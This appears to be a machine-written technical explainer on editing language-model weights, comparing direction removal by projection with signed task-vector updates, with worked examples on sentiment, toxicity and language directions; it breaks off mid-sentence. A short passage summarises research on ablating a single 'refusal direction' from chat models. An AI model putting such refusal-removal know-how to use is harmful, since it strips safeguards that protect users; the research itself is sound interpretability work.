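# Removing parameter directions versus adding signed updates as ways to edit model behavior

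## Weights, directions and the two kinds of edit

Weight editing changes what a trained neural network does by directly altering its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Researchers edit weights to make a model forget a task, for example, or to stop it producing toxic text. Many such edits fall into two families. A removal, also called an ablation, deletes something already in the weights. The editor either sets a component to zero or takes a direction out of a matrix, so that the matrix's output no longer has any component along that direction. A signed update adds a change whose sign and size the editor chooses.

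Deleting a direction inside a network and pushing against it are different edits, and one can work where the other does almost nothing, even when both would be expected to make the model less toxic. People confuse the two partly because they use "direction" for vectors in several different spaces, and "removing a behavior" for edits that produce quite different weights.

### Weight matrices and the residual stream

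Most weights are in matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns takes in a list of k numbers, x, and returns a list of d numbers, Wx. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, each of the form b aᵀ. Each component measures how far the input points along a and multiplies b by that amount, so it reads one input direction and writes one output direction.

Language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token a transformer carries along a vector with hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the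 stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's initial embedding. The attention modules mainly move information between token positions. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, computing W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Here W₁ reads from the stream and W₂ writes to it. Attention has its own reading matrices (query, key and value) and its own writing matrix (output). The formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it.

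Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it. Removing a direction from one matrix that writes to the stream therefore doesn't clear that direction from the stream, because the embedding and all the other layers can still write along it. Later layers also apply nonlinear functions to the sum of these outputs, so doubling what one matrix writes need not double the effect on the model's answer.

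### Directions in three spaces

A direction is a unit vector, a list of numbers with total length one. It says which way but not how far.

Vectors in activation space are the network's internal states, such as the contents of the residual stream. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives sentiment and language identity as simple examples, and truthfulness and political ideology as more complex ones. If φ is such a direction and h is the current state, the product φᵀh roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of φ shifts the model's behavior. Activation steering adds a vector of this kind, called a steering vector, while the model runs and doesn't change the weights.

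Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite exceptions in which representations are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

A direction can also lie in the output space of one weight matrix. When the matrix writes to the residual stream, its outputs have the same coordinates as the stream, so a steering vector, scaled to unit length, can serve as the direction d. The product dᵀW is a row of k numbers that give how much W writes along d per unit of each input. These numbers can be close to zero even when d is prominent in the stream, if other components write along d. Within one layer, the direction that neurons read can also differ from the one they write, because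 the first depends on the input weights and the second on the output weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) computes both as residual-stream vectors for a group of MLP neurons, one that most strongly activates the neurons and one that they write when they fire.

Parameter space is much bigger than activation space. A model with seven billion weights is a single point in a space of seven billion dimensions, one for each weight. A direction in this space specifies which weights to raise, which to lower and which to leave alone, and in what proportions. A steering vector with a few thousand entries isn't a direction in parameter space. Turning it into a weight edit requires deciding which matrices to change and which inputs should trigger the new output.

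### Fine-tuning, deltas and LoRA

Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already gone through general training (the base model) on narrower data. The delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a single matrix as ΔW = W_post − W_pre.

Deltas are usually small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed individual weights by less than 0.002, though continued pretraining could change them by around 0.03. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognize patterns in financial charts. In the attention operators they examined, the delta averaged about 1% of the size of the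 base weights.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating the delta as an object in its own right, a task vector τ, which an editor can scale and then add to a model:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Here θ is the full list of weights and λ is the coefficient. Starting from the base model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 changes nothing. Negation uses a negative λ to try to weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught.

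Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a model can still work after this kind of arithmetic because fine-tuning typically changes the weights too little to leave the base model's loss basin, a region of parameter space where the model's error remains low. The error has no high barrier along the straight line between two models in the same basin, which covers values of λ from 0 to 1. Negation moves the weights past the base model and off this segment, so whether the model still works there has to be tested.

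LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a fine-tuning method that builds the delta in a compact form. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. The delta BA is a sum of at most r rank-one components. B starts at zero, so training begins from the base model. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues also multiply the adapter's output by a constant, α/r, so the delta that acts on the model is (α/r)BA. Adding or subtracting BA without this constant may make the edit the wrong size.

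### One weight, three edits

If a weight is 10 in the base model and 10.5 after fine-tuning, its delta is 0.5. Suppose fine-tuning also taught the model an unwanted behavior that an editor wants to remove.

| Edit | Calculation | New value | Change from the fine-tuned value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing | set the weight to 0 | 0 | −10.5 |
| Reversion | 10.5 − 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Negation | 10 − 0.5 | 9.5 | −1.0 |

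Zeroing sets the weight to 0, which removes the base value of 10 along with the change from fine-tuning. Reversion restores the base value, undoing the fine-tuning for this weight. Negation subtracts the delta from the base value, which moves the weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, to a value that neither model had.

The literature calls all three edits "removal". Ilharco and colleagues describe negating a task vector to remove undesirable behaviors. Liao and colleagues describe restoring pretrained values as removing an update, and projecting a direction out of a matrix as removing the direction. From here on, "removal" means only zeroing or projection, and the other two edits keep their own names.

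The phrase "subtracting the adapter" has a similar problem, since the result depends on the starting point. Subtracting a LoRA delta from the fine-tuned model restores the base model, which is reversion. Hu and colleagues do this to switch a model from one task to another. Negation means subtracting the delta from the base model instead.

Zeroing weights in a real model generally moves it in a different direction in parameter space from the task vector. For a single weight, the three edits differ only in degree. If the weight is written as 10 + 0.5λ, reversion is λ = 0, negation is λ = −1, and zeroing is λ = −20. But if a second weight went from −3 to −2.9, its delta is 0.1 and zeroing it takes λ = +30, so no single λ zeroes both weights.

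The difference also affects behavior. Yu and colleagues set a random 90% of the deltas to zero, which returned those weights to their base values, and scaled up the remaining deltas to compensate. Their fine-tuned models performed almost as well as before. When they instead set 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves to zero, performance collapsed, in some cases to nearly zero.

Projection, W′ = W − d dᵀW, is the equivalent of zeroing for a direction in a matrix's output space. Like zeroing, it removes content from both the base weights and the delta. In the chart model of Liao and colleagues, the fine-tuned attention operators contained on average 28.4 times as much along the projected directions as the delta alone did. The projection therefore removed mostly pretrained content, even though the researchers had found the directions from the delta.

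### The same direction, different effects

One way to edit a matrix is to project out a direction d in its output space. Another is to add a signed update that writes along d. Although both edits act along the same direction, one can change the model's behavior when the other does not.

Tang and colleagues have a formula that helps to set up the problem. They measure an edit by the change in loss, a number that summarizes a model's errors on some set of data. If E is the edit and ∇L the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss L changes with each weight, then

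L(W + E) − L(W) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇L(W + tE), E⟩ dt

The effect of a small edit E is roughly ⟨∇L(W), E⟩, because the gradient hardly changes between W and W + E. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Under this approximation, reversing the sign of E reverses the sign of the effect, and doubling E doubles the effect. For a large edit, the gradient at the end may be very different from the gradient at the start, and the approximation fails.

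In a signed update, the editor chooses both the sign and the size of E. A projection lets the editor choose only d, and E then subtracts whatever W already writes along d, which may be a lot or almost nothing. Replacing d with −d gives exactly the same projection. Two edits can therefore share a direction but differ in most of what determines their effects.

### Judging an edit

An edit has to change the target behavior without much collateral damage, the loss of abilities it was not meant to touch. Measuring only the target behavior can be badly misleading. Ilharco and colleagues trained a language model to do worse on toxic text. The resulting model produced no toxic output, but its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) on ordinary Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to over ten billion.

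Even a clean result doesn't show that the direction mattered, because almost any edit of the same size might have had the same effect. A matched control tests this by using an edit of the same size or rank along a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the control disturbs the weights about as much while mostly missing the direction under study.

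Papers differ in how they match random controls to the real edit. *DV-Lens* (2026) picks random columns with original norms close to those of the edited ones and scales the random change to the same size, both per column and in total. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) runs two controls, one on random columns of the same layers and one on the chosen columns with a random direction, to separate the effect of the columns from that of the direction. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) moves the same rows of a robot model's weights as the real edit, by the same distances but in random directions. The robot succeeded in 652 of 762 trials afterwards, against 657 before, so disturbing those rows was not enough to help. This control and the one in *DV-Lens* each used a single random draw, so neither measures how much the result varies between draws.

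Matching by size also works only if the original edit left a working model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that an aggressive LoRA setting wrecked a Mistral language model, and that random noise of the same size wrecked it too. In that case, the comparison can't show whether the edit's direction mattered.

A random control keeps the size of the edit fixed and varies its direction. To find out why a removal and a signed update along the same direction behave differently, an experimenter needs to keep the direction fixed and vary only the sign or the size.

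## Removing a direction: what the edit does to the weights

Sentiment is a convenient example for explaining projection because language models represent it fairly simply. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in activation space, with positive text toward one end and negative text toward the other. Ablating this direction in a model classifying film reviews removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. The ablation edited activations while the model ran, whereas a projection makes the same kind of deletion permanently in the weights of one matrix.

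### Deriving the projection

Let d be the sentiment direction, scaled to length one, and let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For an input x, the matrix writes y = Wx. The number dᵀy measures how far y goes along d, so the part of y that lies along d is d dᵀy. Subtracting this part leaves

y′ = y − d dᵀy = Wx − d dᵀWx = (W − d dᵀW)x

The bracket doesn't contain x, so the single matrix W′ = W − d dᵀW removes the component along d from the output for every input. Multiplying by dᵀ confirms this, since dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0 because dᵀd = 1. Some modules also add a constant vector b, called a bias, to their output. The bias can still add a component along d unless the editor also replaces b with b − d dᵀb.

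For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), then dᵀW = (2, 3), so the output of W along d increases by 2 per unit of the first input and by 3 per unit of the second. The edit subtracts d dᵀW, which has rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). The resulting matrix W′ has rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6), and both of its columns are perpendicular to d.

The edit deletes a rank-one component of W, which produces output along d from whichever inputs W already connected to d. In this example, the size of the edit, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. No smaller change would stop W from producing output along d.

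The same formula works for several directions at once. To reduce toxic text, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, sum v vᵀ over a few perpendicular unit vectors v to get a matrix P. They then replace the writing matrices W of a model's MLPs with W′ = (I − P)W, where I is the identity matrix.

A projection removes everything W writes along d, including anything unrelated to the intended concept. Zeroing one neuron is the case where d has 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that neurons important for one concept are often important for others. Masking neurons only when their activation was in the range typical of the target concept, rather than on all inputs, reduced unintended damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. This restricted masking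 can't become a fixed change to W because it depends on each neuron's current activation.

The projection is the same for d and −d because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = d dᵀ. Uppaal and colleagues found their directions from the differences between the embeddings of paired toxic and non-toxic sentences. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its difference but leaves the resulting projection unchanged, which can help when some labels are wrong. Their edit worked almost as well with half the labels wrong, while a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, got worse. But reversing every label would also give the same edited model, because the projection contains no information about which end of the direction is toxic.

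### From removal to amplification

Multiplying the deleted piece by a number a gives a family of edits:

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

The edited matrix writes (1 − a) times as much along d as before, and everything perpendicular to d stays the same. With the matrix from the example:

| a | What W′ writes along d, per unit of each input | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | (2.6, 3.9) | amplifies |
| 0 | (2, 3) | no change |
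| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | weakens |
| 1 | (0, 0) | removes |
| 2 | (−2, −3) | reflects |

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding family of edits for activations, h − β⟨h, s⟩s, where h is the activation and s is the steering vector, scaled to unit length. They use β = 1 to erase a concept and β = 2 to replace it with its opposite, and note that both edits can be made directly in the weight matrices.

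Full removal is the only edit in this family that destroys information in the matrix. For any other a, an editor who knows d and a can recover the original matrix by adding a/(1 − a) times d dᵀW′ to W′. A partly weakened direction is therefore still available to later layers, but at a smaller scale.

Setting a = −0.3 strengthens whichever sentiment an output already has, positive or negative. To make all outputs more positive, the edit must add something that doesn't depend on W's output, such as a positive multiple of d in the bias.

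Experiments on language identity have used both signs of *a*. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected the directions that separate a model's average activations in different languages. They weakened these directions in the middle layers to keep language from interfering with reasoning, and restored them in the upper layers so that the model would still answer in the language of the question. Average accuracy on multilingual math problems rose in all ten models tested, usually by one to three percentage points.

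Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried 37 versions of this kind of edit on the model Qwen2.5-7B. Their reference schedule used a = 0.3 in the middle layers and a = −0.3 in the upper ones. The most accurate version, a half-strength edit to ten directions, raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of responses in the right language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, so the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Projecting with a = 1 along one direction raised that joint score slightly, to 64.2%. The number of directions therefore mattered as well as the strength, and a full removal could do less harm than a partial one. Both teams edited activations rather than weights.

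### What the existing weights decide

Suppose a behavior score measures how positive a model's reviews are. Let θ be the list of the model's weights and g the gradient of the score. Under the small-edit approximation from the previous section, an edit E changes the score by about g·E. Now take a unit vector u in parameter space:

- Removing u subtracts (u·θ)u from the weights, which changes the score by about −(u·θ)(u·g).
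- Adding αu changes the score by about α(u·g).

Both expressions contain u·g, the sensitivity of the score to movement along u. A signed update multiplies u·g by a number the editor chooses, while a removal multiplies it by −(u·θ), which training has already fixed. A removal therefore lowers the score only if u·θ and u·g have the same sign, and it has very little effect if u·θ is close to zero, however sensitive the score is.

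If a model has two weights, θ = (3, −2), and the gradient is g = (1, 1), raising either weight raises the score. Zeroing the first weight moves it down from 3 to 0, which lowers the score by 3. Zeroing the second moves it up from −2 to 0, which raises the score by 2, so an editor who wanted less of the behavior would get more of it. Subtracting 1 from either weight would lower the score by 1.

Projecting out a direction d in a matrix's output space changes the weights for every input, and the effects on the score can partly cancel across inputs even when d is relevant to the behavior. If G is the gradient arranged in the same shape as W, the projection changes the score by about −(dᵀW)·(dᵀG). In the earlier example, dᵀW was (2, 3). Suppose dᵀG = (1, −1). Removing the component along d from the first input's weights lowers the score by 2, but removing it from the second input's weights raises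 the score by 3, so the projection raises the score by 1. A signed update d cᵀ with c = (−1, 1) also changes the output only along d, but it lowers the score by 2.

### Saliency in pruning

Researchers have long used this calculation for pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. The estimated effect of deleting a weight is its saliency. For a single weight w and training loss L, *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives it as

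−w (dL/dw) + ½ w² (d²L/dw²)

The first term is the removal formula above, applied to the loss. Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun et al., 1990) keeps only the second term. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) states that the method assumes training has converged, so the gradient is zero, and that the weights don't interact. At a minimum of the loss the second term can't be negative, so the method never predicts an improvement and only ranks weights by how much deleting them would raise the loss.

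Training doesn't minimize a behavior score, so the score's gradient is usually not zero, and deleting a weight can raise or lower the score. Methods that keep the first-order term sometimes discard its sign. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), for example, uses the absolute value of gradient times activation. That makes sense for pruning, where the goal is to remove whatever changes the loss least, but a person editing behavior needs the sign.

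*Compress to Impress* (2025) keeps the sign of the gradient. The method splits a matrix into rank-one components, each with a positive strength σ, and computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to each σ. By the first-order formula, deleting a component changes the loss by about −σg, so deletion should lower the loss when g is positive. The paper's stated rule is the opposite, to prune components whose values are large and negative. The two rules agree only if the paper's values are the negative of the gradient, which is the direction in which training would move σ.

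The linear estimate is least reliable for large changes, which removal usually involves. Deleting a weight changes it by its full value, and *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) warns that the error can be high when that value isn't small. In the two-weight example, a second derivative of 1 for the first weight would add ½ × 3² = 4.5 to the estimate, so zeroing that weight would raise the score by 1.5 instead of lowering it by 3.

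The same work found that these estimates fail when a whole group of weights is removed at once, and that ranking weights by size did better. One reason is that the weights interact. In the example, the estimated change in the score from zeroing both weights is −3 + 2 = −1. If the mixed second derivative is −0.5 and the other second derivatives are zero, the interaction adds 3, and the total is +2. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor to Optimal Brain Damage that takes these interactions into account but still relies on a second-order approximation around the current weights.

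### Why zero is not neutral

A projection sets the component along d to zero for every input. Activations often aren't centered on zero, so a zero component may not represent the absence of a concept. Suppose the sentiment component averages 12 on positive reviews and 8 on negative ones. A neutral review would be near 10. Removal moves all of them to 0, far below the negative average and possibly outside the range that later layers received in training.

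*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation deletes both. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some reference data, so it deletes only the variation. The variation gives later layers information about the particular input, but those layers may also depend on the mean, which is the same for every input.

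*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. "Spoofing" occurs when the replacement value makes the model treat the input as a different one, or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. In GPT-2 small, on a task about completing sentences with the right name, replacing the median component's output with the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean output, so most of the damage from zeroing was due to the choice of zero rather than the missing information.

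The most extreme cases involve massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream whose magnitudes are above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting them to zero at one layer destroyed the performance of two Llama 2 models, while setting them to their means left perplexity on Wikipedia text at about 5. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Setting the activations to zero raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441, while setting them to their means left it at 7.26. But zeroing raised Phi-4's perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23, and the researchers found no clear way to predict which models it would break.

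Zero ablation sometimes has a similar effect to mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced accuracy on grammar tests when applied to the same units. The correlation between the two reductions was at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were very close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads important for math in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on grade-school problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between samples.

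For raw weights, zero is usually a typical value. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced selected weights with either zero or the matrix's average weight, and the two had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. Zero can still be atypical for the matrix's output, because inputs have nonzero means and a matrix whose entries average zero can produce a large constant component along d.

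Removing a direction can shift a model toward a specific default, which in the case of language was English. When Zhao and colleagues projected out the language directions, activations for other languages moved toward the English cluster, while the English ones hardly changed. As they removed more directions, the model increasingly answered in English whatever the language of the question.

A direction can also be nearly the same as the mean. Uppaal and colleagues found that the average embedding of their non-toxic text mostly encoded common words and punctuation. When the directions they projected out of GPT-2 included this average, toxicity fell from 48% to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. They avoided this by first making the toxic directions perpendicular to the average. Non-toxic text then has a mean of zero along each direction, so zero is a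 reasonable value to set. With this correction, toxicity was 26.8% and perplexity was 32.5.

### Affine concept editing

Another solution is to keep d and change the value that replaces the deleted component. An affine function can do this because, unlike a linear function, it can add a constant. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) reports that projecting one language's activations onto another language's subspace made the model much worse at predicting text. Shifting that subspace to pass through the first language's mean, which adds a constant to the projection, removed most of the damage, especially in the middle layers.

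Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, use the same idea to control behavior. They point out that the typical level of a behavior is rarely "none" and that typical activations are often far from zero. In their method, affine concept editing, r⁻ is the mean activation when a concept is absent, r⁺ is the mean when it is present, and r = r⁺ − r⁻. With d as r scaled to length one, the edit is

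v′ = v − d dᵀv + d dᵀr⁻ + αr

The second term removes the current component along d, the third adds back the average component for text without the concept, and the last adds a signed amount. If positive sentiment is the concept in the earlier example, α = 0 sets each input's component along d to 8, α = 0.5 sets it to the neutral 10, and α = 1 sets it to 12, while plain removal sets it to 0. Adding αr without removing anything would shift every input equally and preserve the differences between them.

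The correction can also go into the weights. After projecting d out of W and its bias, the editor adds m d to the bias, where m is the average amount that the module should write along d. Only the bias differs from plain removal. If the module has no bias, the editor must add one.

Whether the edited model works at all can depend on the constant. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in activation space mediates refusal in a range of chat models. Marshall and colleagues tested plain removal on an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and the model's output became nonsense. With the affine correction, the same model produced coherent text. They concluded from its activations that plain removal was too strong a change in this network, though not in Llama 2.

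### LEACE

Affine concept editing corrects where the deleted component ends up, but it doesn't account for the component's possible correlation with other useful features. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) deals with both problems. *LEACE* (2023) defines an edit as successful if no linear classifier can then predict the concept better than one that always gives the same answer. This holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, so positive and negative reviews, for example, would need to have the same average.

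Many edits achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It subtracts the overall mean μ and then rescales the data so that the variance is equal in all directions, a step called whitening. It finds the part of the result that lies in the directions correlated with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the original activation. For a concept with two classes, if δ is the difference between their means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible), this comes to

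x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

An ordinary projection measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE subtracts along δ but measures along Σ⁻¹δ, which adjusts for correlations between features, so it is generally an oblique projection. Because the formula uses x − μ, it leaves the overall mean unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that plain removal equals LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. Like other affine edits, LEACE can be folded into the preceding weight matrix and its bias.

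An experiment on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, shows how much these adjustments matter. *LEACE* erased this information from the input to every layer of several language models and measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits before the edit and still 0.69 with random subspaces of the same rank erased. With LEACE it needed 1.73. With SAL, an older method that has no bias term and doesn't adjust for correlations, it needed 3.24, more than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Both methods erase the same linear information, so SAL's extra damage came from how it erased that information. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the missing bias term from that of the missing adjustment for correlations.

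LEACE guarantees erasure only against linear classifiers, and only on data with the same statistics as the data used to fit it. The guarantee concerns prediction loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups with equal means can still differ in how a linear score ranks their members. For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction after whitening, and nonlinear information about the concept can remain.

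Ordinary projections have no such guarantee, and testing them only with classifiers trained before the projection can overstate how much they remove. Punglia and colleagues estimated language directions on one set of math problems and projected them out of activations from another set. At selected layers, classifiers trained before the projection fell from near-perfect accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. New classifiers trained on the projected activations still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

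## Adding and subtracting a fine-tuning update

The sign of a task vector τ is meaningful because fine-tuning on examples of a behavior moves the weights toward more of that behavior. In the formula θ_new = θ + λτ, a positive coefficient λ should therefore strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it. Removing a direction d by projection doesn't offer this choice, because d and −d give the same edit.

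### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues used this formula for two operations besides negation. Addition sums the vectors of several tasks to give one model several skills. Analogy is for tasks where A is to B as C is to D, and it estimates a missing vector from the other three:

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Suppose an editor wants a model to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The editor starts with the vector for Amazon sentiment, adds a vector from training on unlabeled Yelp text and subtracts one from training on unlabeled Amazon text. The subtraction cancels what the two unlabeled runs have in common and leaves the difference between Yelp and Amazon text. With the language model T5-small, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on Yelp labels. With T5-large, the gain was only 0.1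 points.

Addition worked well for CLIP on eight image tasks. Models with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that the vectors interfere little because they are nearly perpendicular, except for similar tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. But even perpendicular vectors can change some individual weights in opposite directions.

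Some papers use "negation" to mean reversion. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) subtracts τ from the fine-tuned model.

### The original negation tests

For the image tests, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of the eight tasks, which ranged from satellite images to traffic signs, and negated each vector separately. They used accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, as the control. For the text tests, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, negated that vector and counted toxic outputs among 1,000 generations. They used perplexity on Wikipedia text as the control. They chose λ using held-out data.

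| Edit | CLIP: target tasks | CLIP: ImageNet | GPT-2: toxic outputs | GPT-2: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The CLIP figures are for the largest of three models. The random vector had the same size as the task vector in every layer. It did the same damage on ImageNet as the negated vector, but lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the negated vector. The forgetting therefore came from the direction of the edit. The random vector is a weaker control in GPT-2, where it changed neither measure while the negated vector disturbed the model slightly.

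Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the target data, and it wrecked both models, probably because a loss has no upper limit. Training can keep raising the loss on toxic comments, and a model can achieve this by predicting all text badly. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments produces a model that still writes fluent English, so its delta contains little that would destroy fluency when reversed. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments also avoided this collapse but did slightly worse than negation on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

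The GPT-2 results also show why adding and subtracting an update rarely have equal measured effects. Adding the toxic vector raised the share of toxic outputs by about 52 percentage points, but subtracting it could lower the share by at most 4.8 points because the base model was rarely toxic.

### Why reversing the sign reverses the effect

Let s(λ) be a score for some behavior after adding λτ to the base model. For small λ,

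s(λ) ≈ s(0) + aλ + ½bλ²

where a = τ·∇s is the slope along τ at the base model and b = τᵀHτ is the curvature, H being the matrix of second derivatives. The term aλ changes sign with λ, but the term ½bλ² doesn't. If a = 4 and b = 2, then λ = 1 raises the score by 5 and λ = −1 lowers it by 3. With λ = ±0.1 the changes are +0.41 and −0.39, which are almost opposite. The sign of an edit is most reliable when the edit is small.

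This approximation is less reliable for negation than for moving partway toward the fine-tuned model. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the same expansion to calculate how far a model's output departs from a straight line between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Without higher-order terms, the departure is λ(1 − λ)/2 times the curvature. Between the two models, this factor is largest at λ = ½, where it equals 1/8. Putting λ = −1 or λ = 2 into the same formula gives a factor of 1 in absolute value, eight times as large.

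How small an update must be for a linear prediction of its effect to hold depends on the model and the direction. In a test on language models, *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved the weights of a single MLP layer along the gradient of an output score. The linear prediction matched the actual change for steps up to a length of 0.01 and failed at 0.1. The gradient is a favorable case because no other direction has a steeper slope for the same length, and a task vector may leave the linear range sooner.

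The curvature term may also explain a common pattern in collateral damage. If τ has little first-order effect on a control task, the λ² term dominates there, and doubling λ should roughly quadruple the damage. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transferred negated task updates between different image models. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 increased forgetting of the target task from 23.0 to 35.2 points. Damage on the control benchmarks rose about fourfold, from 1.0 to 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and from 1.7 to 6.7 on ImageNet. Raising λ beyond 1 made the model worse overall, lowering performance on both the target and the controls.

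Large positive coefficients have a similar limit. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and extended the weight change beyond the last checkpoint. In one case, scores on a mathematics competition improved until the change was about three times as large as the one training produced, then declined. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) found that, in a robot policy, positive and negative coefficients had different effects even when they were equal in size.

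### Weight disentanglement

Linearity would explain task arithmetic neatly, but it turns out not to be the full explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested it by replacing CLIP with its own linear approximation around the base weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

They then applied the usual task vectors to this linear model. The average accuracy of the smallest model with all eight vectors added fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. It should have stayed the same if only the linear term mattered, so CLIP evidently uses nonlinear effects of the update when it performs the tasks. Negation worked better in the linear model, lowering accuracy on the target tasks to 14.8%, compared with 24.0% in the original model, while accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same.

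The researchers argue that task arithmetic requires a different property, weight disentanglement. A model has it for a set of tasks if

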